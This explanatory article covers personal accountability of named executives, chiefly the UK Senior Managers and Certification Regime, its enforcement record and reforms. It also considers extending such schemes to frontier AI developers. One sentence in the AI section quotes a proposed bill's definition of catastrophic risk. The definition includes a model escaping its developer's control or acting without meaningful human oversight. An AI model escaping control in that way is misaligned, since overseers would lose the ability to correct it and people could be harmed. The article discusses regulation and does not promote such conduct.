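# Personal accountability of named executives for AI risk

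## Why name individuals as well as companies?

Personal accountability, as regulators use the term, means that a named person in a company must answer for how the company handles a particular risk, while the company remains accountable too. The best-known scheme of this kind is the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms. A bank must tell its regulators which executive is responsible for which risk, and they can pursue that executive personally if something goes wrong and he or she did too little to prevent it. Some people want a similar scheme for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, where a bad decision could, in the worst case, harm a great many people who never dealt with the company.

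### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People often use "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably, which makes the debate harder to follow. Responsibility is about whose job something is. Accountability is about who has to explain afterwards how the job went, to someone with the standing to judge the explanation. Liability is about who pays or is punished.

Suppose thieves copy an AI model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. The company's head of security was responsible for preventing the theft. She is accountable if the board or a regulator can require her to explain what she did and judge it inadequate. The company is liable if a court orders it to compensate the people the thieves go on to harm, and she may not have to pay anything herself.

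Responsibility, accountability and liability can fall on different parties. A chief executive can be accountable for work that someone else does, and a company can be liable even if no individual in it did anything wrong. The British banks that failed in 2008 had a more basic problem, because nobody had established who was responsible for many of the important tasks.

### What happens when only the company pays

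Courts and regulators usually go after the company, for good reasons. A company is a legal person that can own property, owe damages and pay a fine. It normally has far more money than any of its employees, and a victim who sues it may not need to find out which employee made the mistake. In theory, when a fine costs the shareholders money, they press the board, and the board disciplines the managers.

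The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards spent nearly a year examining why that had not worked in banking. Parliament set it up in July 2012, after bank staff were found to have rigged LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, according to the UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* (2013). Its members were MPs and peers, including the Archbishop of Canterbury. Its final report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), is the founding document of the UK scheme. The commission's work followed a bank rescue on which the taxpayer's cash outlay had peaked at £133 billion.

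The Commission thought shareholders should bear part of any fine, so that they had a continuing reason to watch how the bank behaved. But it doubted that they would do much monitoring. Even the largest investors own a small slice of a big bank. They gain without limit when risks pay off and can lose no more than their stake, and before the crisis some of them were complaining that banks were too cautious. The fines had been "pitiful" next to what the banks gained from the misconduct. Senior bankers, meanwhile, had what the Commission called a "one-way bet", in which they won either a huge amount or slightly less, and taxpayers and others covered the losses.

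When something went wrong, executives had two ways to avoid blame. The first was to say that a committee had made the decision together, so no one person was at fault. The Commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects committed the murder together. The second was to say that they had not known what was happening below them. This was often true, but the Commission suspected that some executives had understood that nobody would punish them for what they could not see, and had "promptly donned the blindfolds".

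That last finding is a stronger argument for naming individuals than the familiar complaint that fines are too small, because regulators can raise fines. If individuals are held accountable only when someone can prove what they knew, they have a reason to know less, and a larger fine on the company does not by itself remove that reason.

The UK already had a scheme for individuals at the time, the Approved Persons Regime. Regulators vetted people before they took certain posts in finance, but the scheme did little after that. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards judged that it had created a "largely illusory impression of regulatory control". In the House of Lords' *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Bill Debate* (2013), a member of the Commission said that, as far as he or she could establish, one person had paid a fine and one more had negotiated an agreement not to practise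 after a collapse that cost the state billions.

The Commission examined the failure of HBOS in more detail than that of any other bank. Two established institutions with a combined market value of around £30 billion merged to form HBOS in 2001. Seven years later that value was gone, and the rival bank Lloyds and the taxpayer had to bail it out. According to the UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013), the corporate lending division had some £25 billion of loan impairments between 2008 and 2011, the Australian and Irish businesses had £14.5 billion, and the treasury division lost £7.2 billion. The Commission held the chairman, Lord Stevenson, and two successive chief executives, Sir James Crosby and Andy Hornby, primarily responsible.

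The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, sanctioned none of the three. It gave Peter Cummings, who had run the corporate division, a life ban and a £500,000 fine, as the trade site Risk.net reported in *FSA fine for Cummings signals greater focus on individual culpability*. The Commission accepted that Cummings was responsible for "some staggering losses". But it objected that other divisions had also lost disastrous sums, under a strategy set by the board, and nobody had held their heads to account in the same way. It also worried that punishing a few isolated people feeds the myth of a few rotten apples. Pursuing individuals can therefore go wrong, because an enforcer short of evidence may end up pursuing whoever is easiest to prove a case against.

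The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority replaced the FSA in 2013. In January 2016, as the FCA recorded, they announced investigations into certain former HBOS senior managers. They gathered more than two million documents, interviewed the managers and tried to work out who had held which roles and responsibilities before 2008. According to the FCA (2022), the independent committees that decide such cases for each regulator concluded that neither regulator should take action. The Bank of England's *Cost of the investigations into HBOS Senior Managers* (2022) put the cost at about £7.24 million.

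The committees may well have been right on the facts, so this does not necessarily mean that guilty people got away. But with two million documents involved, part of the work was to reconstruct responsibilities that a clear record could have settled at the start. The law was also not the only obstacle. Andrew Green, a barrister who reviewed the FSA's enforcement decisions on HBOS, told the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons that its enforcement staff had taken a "very negative approach" to cases against senior bankers, giving up on winning before they had investigated. The Commission had similarly taken the view that insider-dealing prosecutions had improved less because of new law than because regulators had decided to put time and money into them.

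### Six levers

The Commission's remedy combined several measures, which recur in nearly every later proposal for personal accountability. A regulator can use six tools, each meant to address a different weakness.

1. It can make a firm assign a duty to one person. In the UK scheme a duty of this kind is a prescribed responsibility: the regulator writes it, and the firm must give it to a senior manager, meaning someone whom the regulators have approved for a role on their list of senior posts. This takes away the committee defence. Boards may still decide together and managers may still delegate, but the Bank of England, in accepting the principle, insisted that delegation "must not dilute the responsibility of the most senior individuals".

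2. It can set a standard of conduct, usually "reasonable steps": what a person in that post could reasonably have been expected to do to prevent the breach. Ignorance then stops being much of an excuse, because the inquiry moves from what the executive knew to what he or she did to find out.

3. It can require a signature. In an officer attestation, a named executive states in writing that the company complies with a law or with its own rules. The Commission proposed a cousin of this, a handover certificate in which a departing executive tells the successor what the open problems are. The hope is that people look harder at things they must sign, and the paper also fixes who vouched for what and when.

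4. It can have people vetted. Regulators may approve the most senior appointments themselves and leave the firm to check everyone else who could do serious harm, which in the UK takes the form of a yearly certification that the employee is fit and proper for the role. This lever changes who holds the job, before anything has gone wrong.

5. It can hold back pay. The Commission wanted bankers to wait up to ten years for much of their remuneration, since bad loans take years to show and bonuses had arrived long before. Malus cancels pay that the firm has promised and not yet handed over; clawback recovers pay that the person already has.

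6. It can punish, with a fine, a ban from the industry or, for the gravest cases, prison. The Commission proposed a new crime of reckless misconduct in the management of a bank. It was under "no illusions" about how hard convictions would be, and counted on the threat to give senior people pause.

The Commission heard no case for heavier civil penalties, because regulators could already impose very large fines and permanent bans. Regulators had seldom used these powers because they could not hold any individual responsible for the failure. Punishment in this scheme therefore depends on first assigning responsibilities to individuals. The standard of conduct largely depends on this too, since it is hard to say what steps were reasonable for a person whose job no one had defined.

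The Commission also rejected a cruder idea, suggested by the government, of presuming the directors of any failed bank unfit for such a role again unless they could show otherwise. It expected this to keep good people away from struggling banks and lead the real decision-makers to avoid the title of director. Any scheme that attaches personal risk to a job title has this problem to some degree. The Commission meant to address it with a guideline that formal responsibilities should follow "the realities of power and influence within a bank".

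### Where AI companies stand in December 2026

The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several US laws define these developers by the amount of computation they use in training. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

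The bill covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Losses in share value do not count towards the $1 billion. An incident qualifies only if the model does one of three things. It could give someone assistance that is not publicly available in making or releasing a cyber weapon or a biological, chemical, nuclear or similar weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could escape the control of its developer or user.

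A safety framework is the developer's own written rules for assessing and limiting that risk. The bill would require the framework to explain, among other things, which test results count as a warning, how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. The framework would also have to describe "internal governance practices" for putting the rules into effect. That clause lets the company decide who on its staff puts them into effect.

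As of December 2026, the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction and referral to House committees on 23 July. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes state laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, reports that California's rules have applied since January 2026 and that the rules in the other two states take effect at the start of 2027.

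The main duties in this body of law fall on the company. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that collective safety will depend in part on "frontier developers taking due care", and a developer there is a firm. The federal bill follows the same pattern. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer that broke the transparency rules would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, so one violation lasting a full year could cost $365 million. That is a serious sum, but the company would pay it, and companies in the bill's top tier have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. Wilful breach of a government emergency order would be a crime, but the summary does not specify whether the offender would be the company, its officers or both.

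Other proposals also mostly target companies. Under the CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, third parties would face fewer obstacles when they take an AI developer to court (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want criminal and civil liability for the developers and operators of AI agents involved in hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Australia may go further. Its government plans mandatory safety standards and a new regulator, and a lawyer interviewed in *Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026) described a proposed "failure to prevent" offence that would apply to "a company or individual".

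No US law yet puts named people at frontier developers in a position like that of a UK senior manager, who has an assigned risk and a personal standard to meet. Tsetis (2026), in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, applies the argument about bankers to AI: leaders stand to gain billions from decisions for which they risk "nothing personally", while corporate fines are "just another line item". Tsetis invests in Anthropic and xAI, so he is arguing for a burden on companies he part-owns, but his evidence is his own experience of running a food-supplement business. He also overstates the point a little. Founders with most of their wealth in company shares do lose money when the company fails, and, as he says himself, an executive who misstates revenue to investors can already be held personally accountable. In September 2026 the leaders of several large AI companies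 signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal risk controls, independent audits and board-level oversight of safety.

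## How does the UK Senior Managers Regime work?

Under the Senior Managers Regime, senior managers need a regulator's approval, and each is personally responsible for part of the business. Employers must certify every year that less senior staff who could do serious harm, such as traders and mortgage advisers, are fit for their jobs. A short list of basic standards, called the conduct rules, applies to both groups and to almost all other staff. The main exception is ancillary staff, such as cleaners and receptionists.

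Parliament created the regime in 2013 by amending the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, and two regulators write the detailed rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks whether banks and insurers are financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looks at how firms of all kinds treat their customers and behave in markets. Banks and insurers answer to both. The regime has applied to banks since March 2016, to insurers since December 2018 and to most other financial firms since December 2019. Most of the firms added in 2019 have a lighter version, but the largest and most complex, which the FCA calls Enhanced firms, have duties close to a bank's.

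Suppose Calder Bank, an invented lender, wants to appoint Priya Nair as its head of compliance. Soon after she starts, the bank replaces the software that checks customers' payments for signs of money laundering. The new software skips one type of business account, and nobody notices for eight months.

### Getting approved

The regulators keep a list of senior posts, called senior management functions, which includes the chief executive, the chair, the finance director and the heads of risk, internal audit and compliance. Job titles vary, so the list also has a catch-all post for anyone with overall responsibility for an area who holds no other listed post. According to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), the FCA considered requiring holders of this post to have "equal status" with the executive directors, but dropped the idea after some firms called it too restrictive.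 It expects the holder to be the most senior individual reporting to the board.

In April 2026 the PRA widened one of the listed posts to include some people who run a firm without working for it, such as a large shareholder who tells the chief executive what to do. *Reform of the UK Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (Hayes, Shamsee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the post now covers a firm's controllers, or their representatives, if they have significant influence over its management without sitting on the board. Their involvement in day-to-day management must be sustained.

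Calder, not Nair, applies for the FCA's approval for her to become head of compliance. Calder must first satisfy itself that she is fit and proper, then send the FCA a form with her career history and a statement of what she will be responsible for. The FCA can refuse if it is not satisfied that she is fit and proper, and it doesn't have to prove anything against her at this stage. If the application were for a chief executive, the PRA would decide, with the FCA's consent.

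The law gives the regulators three months to decide an application for approval, and the government wants to cut this to two. The FCA (2026) reported that in its latest quarter it decided 99.7% of applications within three months and 94.7% within two. The PRA's figures were 100% and 98%. Decisions are therefore fairly quick, although firms complain that the forms are too long and require documents of little value.

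Calder must also request regulatory references from everyone who employed Nair in the past six years. Unlike the usual letter confirming dates of employment, these must disclose relevant disciplinary findings, so that people can't hide misconduct at one bank when they move to the next. According to the law firm HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), the FCA's new guidance also covers people who resign during an investigation. Their former employer should consider disclosing the suspected misconduct if it is serious enough to matter and there are good grounds, beyond mere suspicion, for believing it happened. The guidance also cuts the expected reply time from six weeks to four.

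If Nair's predecessor leaves without warning, the regulators let a stand-in cover the post without approval for a short period. Until April 2026, a firm had to obtain approval for a replacement within 12 weeks. It now has 12 weeks to apply, and the candidate can stay in the role until the regulator decides. Some firms asked for six months, but the FCA refused, saying that a firm can always apply for an interim candidate and that good succession plans should make 12 weeks enough in most cases. The FCA also extended the conduct rules for senior managers to stand-ins, so that a firm cannot avoid them by leaving a post temporarily filled.

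### Writing down who answers for what

The regulators' rulebooks list prescribed responsibilities, and Calder must assign a senior manager to each one that applies to the bank. One covers policies and procedures for "countering the risk that the firm might be used to further financial crime", another covers "the firm's treasury management functions", and a third covers managing "the allocation and maintenance of the firm's capital, funding and liquidity". A fourth covers the certification of staff, so a named person is accountable for whether the regime itself works inside the bank.

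These are broad descriptions of subjects, meant to ensure that each subject has an owner. Other rules determine how much capital is enough or which payments to stop. The owner should be the most senior employee or officer responsible for managing the area, which makes it harder for a chief executive to hand an unpleasant subject to a junior colleague. Two senior managers can split a responsibility only in limited circumstances. If splitting were easy, the committee defence could return, with each manager blaming the other.

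In April 2026 the FCA published guidance on which posts are most likely to hold each responsibility and which it would find harder to justify. Some combinations of post and responsibility are in neither category. The FCA explained that nothing about those posts makes them especially suitable or unsuitable, and that seniority over the area matters most.

At Calder, Nair takes the responsibility for financial crime. The bank records this, along with anything else she answers for, in her statement of responsibilities. Each senior manager has one. The bank also has a single responsibilities map, which shows how it has divided the work, who reports to whom and which committees take decisions. Banks, insurers and Enhanced firms need a map, but smaller firms generally do not.

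The two documents are most useful together. A supervisor can read Nair's statement to see what she is responsible for, then check the map for responsibilities that she shares with the head of technology or that nobody holds. Documents like these would have spared the HBOS investigators some of their work, although a bank can draw a clear map that doesn't match how it actually works.

Firms complained to the Treasury that they had to update statements of responsibilities for temporary delegations, interim cover and small changes in reporting lines. Since April 2026 they have had up to six months to notify the regulators of changes, and if there have been several, they need to send only the latest version. Some respondents to the FCA preferred to report changes as they happened, because they feared missed deadlines and statements that no longer matched the responsibilities map.

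The regulators also lose some information. If Calder moved responsibility for financial crime from Nair to a colleague in February and back again in May, the FCA might never receive the February version. Hayes and colleagues note that firms must still keep a full and current set. An investigator can therefore still find out who was responsible on a given day, but only from the bank under investigation.

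Under the handover duty, Calder must take all reasonable steps to give Nair, as a new senior manager, the information she could reasonably expect to need, including unresolved problems and the regulators' concerns. The duty falls on the firm, although the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had wanted a certificate from the person leaving. In practice, the predecessor often writes a handover note. Nair's predecessor uses the note to warn her that the bank's older business accounts store customer details in a different format, and that nobody has tested whether the new software can read it.

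### Certification and the conduct rules

Nair's deputy, Tom Reid, runs the team that investigates suspicious payments. He is not a senior manager, so the FCA does not approve him. Instead, Calder must certify that he is fit and proper for the job and reassess him every year. If it concludes that he is no longer fit, it can't renew his certificate, and he can't continue in that job.

Certification covers far more people than senior manager approval does. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports the FCA's count of about 139,000 people in about 261,000 certified functions. There are more functions than people because one person can hold several. For example, a manager who supervises certified staff and also takes large risks on the firm's behalf might have needed a certificate for each function.

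The conduct rules require everyone they cover to act with integrity, to use due skill, care and diligence, and to be open and cooperative with the regulators. Further rules cover the treatment of customers and proper behaviour in markets. Senior managers have four additional rules. They must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively and to ensure that it complies with regulation. If they delegate, they must choose a suitable person and oversee the work. They must also tell the regulators, without being asked, anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know.

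Nair may therefore leave the software project to Reid and the technology department, but she has to consider whether they can do it and monitor their progress. If she learns in June that the software has been skipping accounts and doesn't disclose it until September, the delay may itself breach the disclosure rule, regardless of how she handled the software.

### After the breach

Calder discovers the fault after eight months, when the police ask about one of the skipped accounts, and reports it to the FCA. The FCA opens an investigation into the bank and then one into Nair.

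Her main exposure is under the statutory duty of responsibility, which lets a regulator act against a senior manager over a breach by the firm. To use it, the FCA must prove four things, on the balance of probabilities:

1. Calder broke a regulatory requirement. The FCA looks at the bank's procedures, the software's records and the payments that it missed, and compares them with the rules on money laundering controls. Criminals may get past good controls, so the fact that they laundered money is not enough.

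2. Nair was a senior manager at the time. The record of her approval settles this in a minute.

3. She was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach happened. The FCA opens her statement of responsibilities and the map. It then checks them against minutes, emails and organisation charts, because the paperwork is evidence of who was in charge and may be wrong. Nair might argue that this was a technology failure and belonged to someone else. Her responsibility for financial crime makes that a hard argument to win, though the FCA may find that the head of technology was responsible as well.

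4. She did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably have been expected to take to stop the breach from happening or continuing. The FCA reads the handover note, the project reports and her correspondence with Reid.

Most of the argument will be about the fourth point. Suppose Nair read the warning about older accounts and asked for a test, and Reid sent her results that looked sound but were wrong. The FCA would probably struggle to make its case. If she instead filed the note and approved the launch based on a one-page summary, the FCA's case would be much stronger, even though the breach is equally bad.

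The FCA can also act against Nair for breaking a conduct rule, which requires some personal fault but not a breach by Calder. Another route is to show that she was knowingly concerned in the bank's breach, which is difficult if she knew nothing about it. The conduct rules overlap considerably with the duty of responsibility, since both require senior managers to take reasonable steps. The duty adds a direct link between a failure by the firm and the person named in the statement.

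If the investigators think they have a case and Nair does not settle, the case goes to decision-makers who did not take part in the investigation. They can issue a warning notice with the proposed penalty and the reasons for it. Nair can respond, and if they decide against her, she can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court that considers the evidence from the beginning. The possible sanctions are a fine with no upper limit, public censure, restriction or suspension of her approval, and a ban from some or all financial work. Calder is not allowed to pay the fine for her. The separate crime of causing a bank to fail does not apply because Calder is still in business.

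### Who has to prove it

Parliament first passed a tougher version. Under the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, the FCA would have had to prove only the first three points in Nair's case. She would then have been guilty of misconduct unless she satisfied the FCA that she had taken reasonable steps. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had recommended reversing the burden of proof. It had rejected a presumption against every director of a failed bank, but this presumption would fall only on the person the bank had assigned the job to.

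In October 2015, five months before the regime began, the government decided to drop the reversed burden of proof, which never applied to anyone. It proposed instead the present duty of responsibility, which puts the burden on the regulator. Parliament enacted the duty in the Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016, and it took effect that May.

The Treasury dropped the reversed burden of proof mainly because it was extending the regime from banks to the rest of the financial industry. That meant tens of thousands of firms, many of them small, and the Treasury thought the burden was disproportionate for the people who ran them. Bankers and their lawyers had also argued that it was unfair to presume someone guilty of misconduct when the penalty could end a career, and that executives would spend their time building files for their own defence. Labour opposed the change in Parliament.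 Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, thought it made little difference to the substance of the regime.

The proportionality argument is convincing for a mortgage broker with six employees but less so for the chief executive of a large bank, because Parliament could have kept the reversed burden of proof for banks and used the milder rule for everyone else. That would have put two standards in one regime, but the regime already treated large and small firms differently in other ways.

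Both versions use the same standard, but they differ in who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If Nair says she telephoned Reid twice about the older accounts, Reid does not remember and nobody made a note, she loses under the 2013 Act, while the FCA probably loses under the present law. A reversed burden would have helped most in cases like HBOS, where investigators arrive years later and know far less than the executive about what happened. It would also have given executives a strong reason to ask questions and keep a record of the answers.

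The UK gained some protection for people who did their jobs properly but cannot prove it. Even an honest manager would find it hard to prove that they supervised a department adequately six years ago, particularly if they have since left and no longer have access to the files. Having to prove this might have deterred careful people from taking the riskiest posts, where they are most useful. Executives who could win a case by producing documents might also have put more effort into the documents than into the controls. Nobody knows how large these effects would have been, because no case ever tested them.

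Bailey's view is plausible for cases with plenty of documents. Once the FCA has shown that the bank broke the rules in Nair's area, it will ask her what she did about it and can require her to answer. A senior manager who cannot show that she did anything is in trouble regardless of who formally bears the burden of proof.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The regime has since come under pressure for its cost. The government announced a review in December 2022. The regulators and the Treasury asked for views in March 2023 and published formal consultations in July 2025. Their shared aim is to cut the regime's burden on firms by 50% while keeping individual accountability.

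HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains that detailed requirements seemed necessary in the Act because confidence in regulators was low after the financial crisis. A decade later, the Treasury believes that several of these requirements add paperwork without improving conduct or governance. Certification drew the most complaints. Large firms described thousands of assessments a year that took up the time of managers, personnel departments and compliance staff, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. A small minority thought that certification supports a sense of personal accountability below the top level, and some feared that standards would become less consistent without it, especially in smaller firms.

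The consultation drew 58 responses. Most of the organisations the Treasury lists are financial firms, their trade associations and professional bodies, with the Financial Services Consumer Panel among the few exceptions. The industry knows best what the regime costs, but its support is weaker evidence that customers would lose nothing, since firms would save the money and customers would bear some of the risk.

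The first changes came on 22 April 2026 in two policy statements, the FCA's PS26/6 and the PRA's PS12/26. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) describes them as a first phase, limited to changes that needed no new legislation. This phase included the longer deadlines for stand-ins and for updating statements. Firms may now also issue certificates by email and combine the yearly check with the annual appraisal. In July the FCA removed overlapping certificates, about 15% of certified roles, and raised some financial thresholds for Enhanced firms by 30% to account for inflation. Neither the April nor the July changes altered the duty of responsibility.

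The second phase needs an Act of Parliament. HM Treasury intends to remove certification, including the yearly renewal, from the 2000 Act and let the regulators decide what should replace it. It would also repeal the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities, and the regulators would set those requirements in their own rules. For some senior posts, firms could assess candidates themselves and notify the regulator instead of waiting for approval. People appointed this way would still be senior managers, with the same duties as the rest.

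One smaller proposal would make it easier to approve someone for a limited time or on conditions. The regulators can already do this, but only by issuing formal notices, which carry a stigma and so are rarely used. Under the plan, a firm could request such an approval, and the regulator would not issue a notice if it agreed.

HFW record that the government introduced the necessary legislation, the Financial Services and Markets Bill, in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. The Lords have passed it. According to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), the Commons received it in September, and it was still there on 27 November. Certification therefore remains a legal requirement. The Treasury has undertaken to time its removal to match the new rules, to avoid a gap.

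On 22 October, before the bill had passed, the regulators opened consultations on how they would use the new powers. EconoTimes reports that the FCA expects the proposals to save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what they spend on complying with the regime, which implies a current cost of around £430 million a year. Firms would still have to check that their staff were competent and suitable, but without the formal certificate. For most staff below senior manager, firms would report disciplinary cases only when these ended in a final written warning or dismissal.

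The FCA accepts that it could have less information and fewer ways of preventing harm, and that this raises risk. It relies on firms' continuing duties and senior managers' accountability as safeguards. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* are less comfortable with letting firms vet some of their own senior appointments. Their concern is reasonable, because approval can keep an unsuitable person out of a job, while the duty of responsibility mostly works by making people fear the consequences of a failure. Relying less on approval is easier to accept in much of finance, where a firm can compensate its customers for a mistake, than it would be where the harm is irreversible.

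Responses are due by 22 January 2027. If the bill passes, the FCA expects to finalise the rules in the first half of that year and bring them into force in the second half.

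## Has naming individuals changed conduct in finance?

Naming individuals has probably changed conduct in finance somewhat, but the evidence is still thin after a decade. Senior managers, compliance staff and supervisors mostly report that executives know more clearly what they are responsible for and take more care over it. But regulators have punished very few senior managers, and nobody has yet shown convincingly that the regime has reduced misconduct towards customers.

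### Investigations and penalties

Between March 2016 and September 2020, the FCA opened 34 investigations under the Senior Managers Regime, closed 11 of them without action and imposed one fine. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020) reports these figures, which the consultancy Bovill obtained under freedom-of-information law. Thirty-four is a small number for a regime that covered almost 50,000 firms by then, but about 48,000 of those firms had joined only in December 2019, so the FCA had had less than a year to find anything wrong at most of them.

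The PRA, which supervises far fewer firms, opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and late 2020, and 16 were still open at the end. Most of its completed cases concerned breaches of the older standards, because investigations take a long time.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2024) obtained later figures from the FCA. The regulator opened 12 cases against senior managers in 2022, 11 in 2023 and only one in the first ten months of 2024. It closed 6, 10 and 16 in the same periods, leaving 23 open. By comparison, the FCA was investigating 336 individuals of all kinds at the end of March 2024. Another law firm, Ashurst, found that the FCA then opened cases more often, with investigations into seven senior managers, including three chief executives, between November 2024 and July 2025.

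The number of cases is a poor measure of how senior managers behave. Their behaviour is very unlikely to have improved that sharply in a year and then worsened again. The change came from the FCA's policy. Its joint head of enforcement said in September 2024 that the regulator was "streamlining our caseload", and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA enforcement* (2025) records a fall in all open enforcement operations from 188 to 130 in the year to March 2025. (An operation is one matter, which may involve several people and firms.)

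Many investigations end with no penalty. According to Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* (2026), the FCA closed 36 operations of all kinds in 2025/26, 44% of them without further action. It issued 21 bans that year and 30 the year before, but these totals also include people outside the regime. There are only a handful of published penalties for breaches of the regime's own rules.

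The cases are also slow. The PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer in 2023 over a computer migration that had failed in 2018. The second case against Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, ended nearly six years after the letter that led to it. His first case took about 13 months, but he settled. Few firms will hire a senior manager who is under investigation, so a long case burdens people whom the regulator later clears as well as those it punishes.

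### The two cases against Jes Staley

In June 2016, three months after the regime began, a Barclays director received an anonymous letter, supposedly from a shareholder. It raised concerns about a senior employee whom Staley had known at a previous employer, and about Staley's part in recruiting that person. Staley thought the letter was an unfair attack and asked the bank's security team to find out who had written it. Colleagues told him that the bank was treating the letter as whistleblowing and that he should not pursue the author. He tried again the following month, mistakenly believing he was now free to. The security team got help from a US law enforcement agency but never identified the author.

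The FCA and the PRA found that Staley had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence. The letter was partly about him, so he had an obvious conflict of interest and should have kept his distance from it. In May 2018 they fined him a total of £642,430, after a discount for settling early. They did not find that he had lacked integrity, and he kept his job. Barclays cut his bonus and had to report to the regulators every year on how it handled whistleblowing.

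This was a fairly mild outcome for a chief executive who had used his company's resources to try to unmask a whistleblower. It was also the first penalty under the regime, and it was imposed on the serving head of one of the country's largest banks. After the financial crisis, the FSA had fined only the head of one division of HBOS, not either of the chief executives above him.

The second case concerned Staley's relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who had been a client of JPMorgan when Staley ran its private bank. After Epstein's arrest in 2019, the FCA asked Barclays how it had satisfied itself that there was nothing improper in the relationship. Barclays replied that October in a letter that Staley had approved but not drafted. The letter claimed that the two men did not have a close relationship and that their last contact was well before Staley joined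 Barclays in 2015.

The FCA later obtained emails between Staley and Epstein. The FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025) quotes Staley describing Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. The two had been in touch in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment. Staley left the bank in November 2021. In October 2023 the FCA announced that it had decided to fine him £1.8 million and ban him from senior roles in finance, and he took the case to the Upper Tribunal.

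The tribunal ruled against Staley on 26 June 2025. It found that he knew the letter was inaccurate when he approved it, and that he had recklessly misled the FCA. Fountain Court Chambers' *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025) lists the three duties the tribunal held he had breached: to act with integrity, to be open and cooperative with regulators, and to disclose what regulators would reasonably expect to know.

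According to Lewis Silkin's *Upper Tribunal upholds ban from financial services industry senior management* (2025), the tribunal found that Staley had a clear motive for playing down the friendship and had no reason to expect that the emails would come out when he described it to Barclays. It also found that some of his evidence was not credible and that he showed no remorse. The tribunal held the earlier investigation against him, because someone who had already been through one should have been especially careful about the wording of the letter.

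The Upper Tribunal upheld Jes Staley's ban but cut his fine to £1.1 million. According to The Irish Times' *Jes Staley fails to overturn ban over Jeffrey Epstein links* (2025), the 40% reduction reflected deferred shares that Barclays had withheld from him. Staley did not seek permission to appeal in time, and the FCA issued its final notice on 23 July 2025.

The cases show that the regulators will pursue a very senior person and can win against a well-funded defence. They are less informative about the regime's main purpose, because both concerned things that Staley did himself, most of them recorded in emails and letters. The FCA did not have to show that Barclays had broken a rule in an area he managed, or work out what steps a reasonable chief executive would have taken to prevent it. His statement of responsibilities and the bank's responsibilities map mattered little. The older Approved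 Persons Regime also had rules on integrity, care and openness with regulators, so similar cases might have been possible under it.

### What firms and supervisors report

If the regime mostly works by making executives more careful, its effects will rarely show up in enforcement cases. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) is the most detailed official attempt to look for them elsewhere. In early 2020 the PRA sent a voluntary survey to 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. Among those who answered, 94% of senior managers and 96% of the teams that administered the regime thought it had meaningfully improved behaviour in the industry. Of the senior managers, 83% reported an improvement in their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues, and 14% reported no change.

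These figures are so high partly because the PRA was surveying firms that it supervises and whose senior appointments it approves. It addressed one part of the survey to the senior manager who oversaw the regime's introduction in the firm, and the other to the team that carried it out. Making the regime work was their job, so saying it had changed nothing would have reflected badly on them too. The PRA acknowledged that a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates is difficult to interpret and advised "a degree of caution".

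Reid objected in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of some 1,500 financial institutions. That seems a smaller problem than possible bias in the answers. A well-chosen sample of 120 firms can represent all 1,500, but surveying every firm would still give biased results if they all had the same reason to answer politely.

The answers that make nobody look good are more useful. Half of the firms said the regime had made the industry more risk-averse, and some attributed this partly to uncertainty about how much they had to document. Parliament may have wanted more caution from banks that had nearly ruined themselves, but it is less welcome if executives spend their time recording decisions instead of improving them.

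The PRA also surveyed its own supervisors in 2019, and around 70% said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account, though they were assessing their own employer's policy. In letters to firms after important meetings, supervisors increasingly asked which senior manager would deal with a particular risk. This gives them a specific person to contact when they want a problem fixed.

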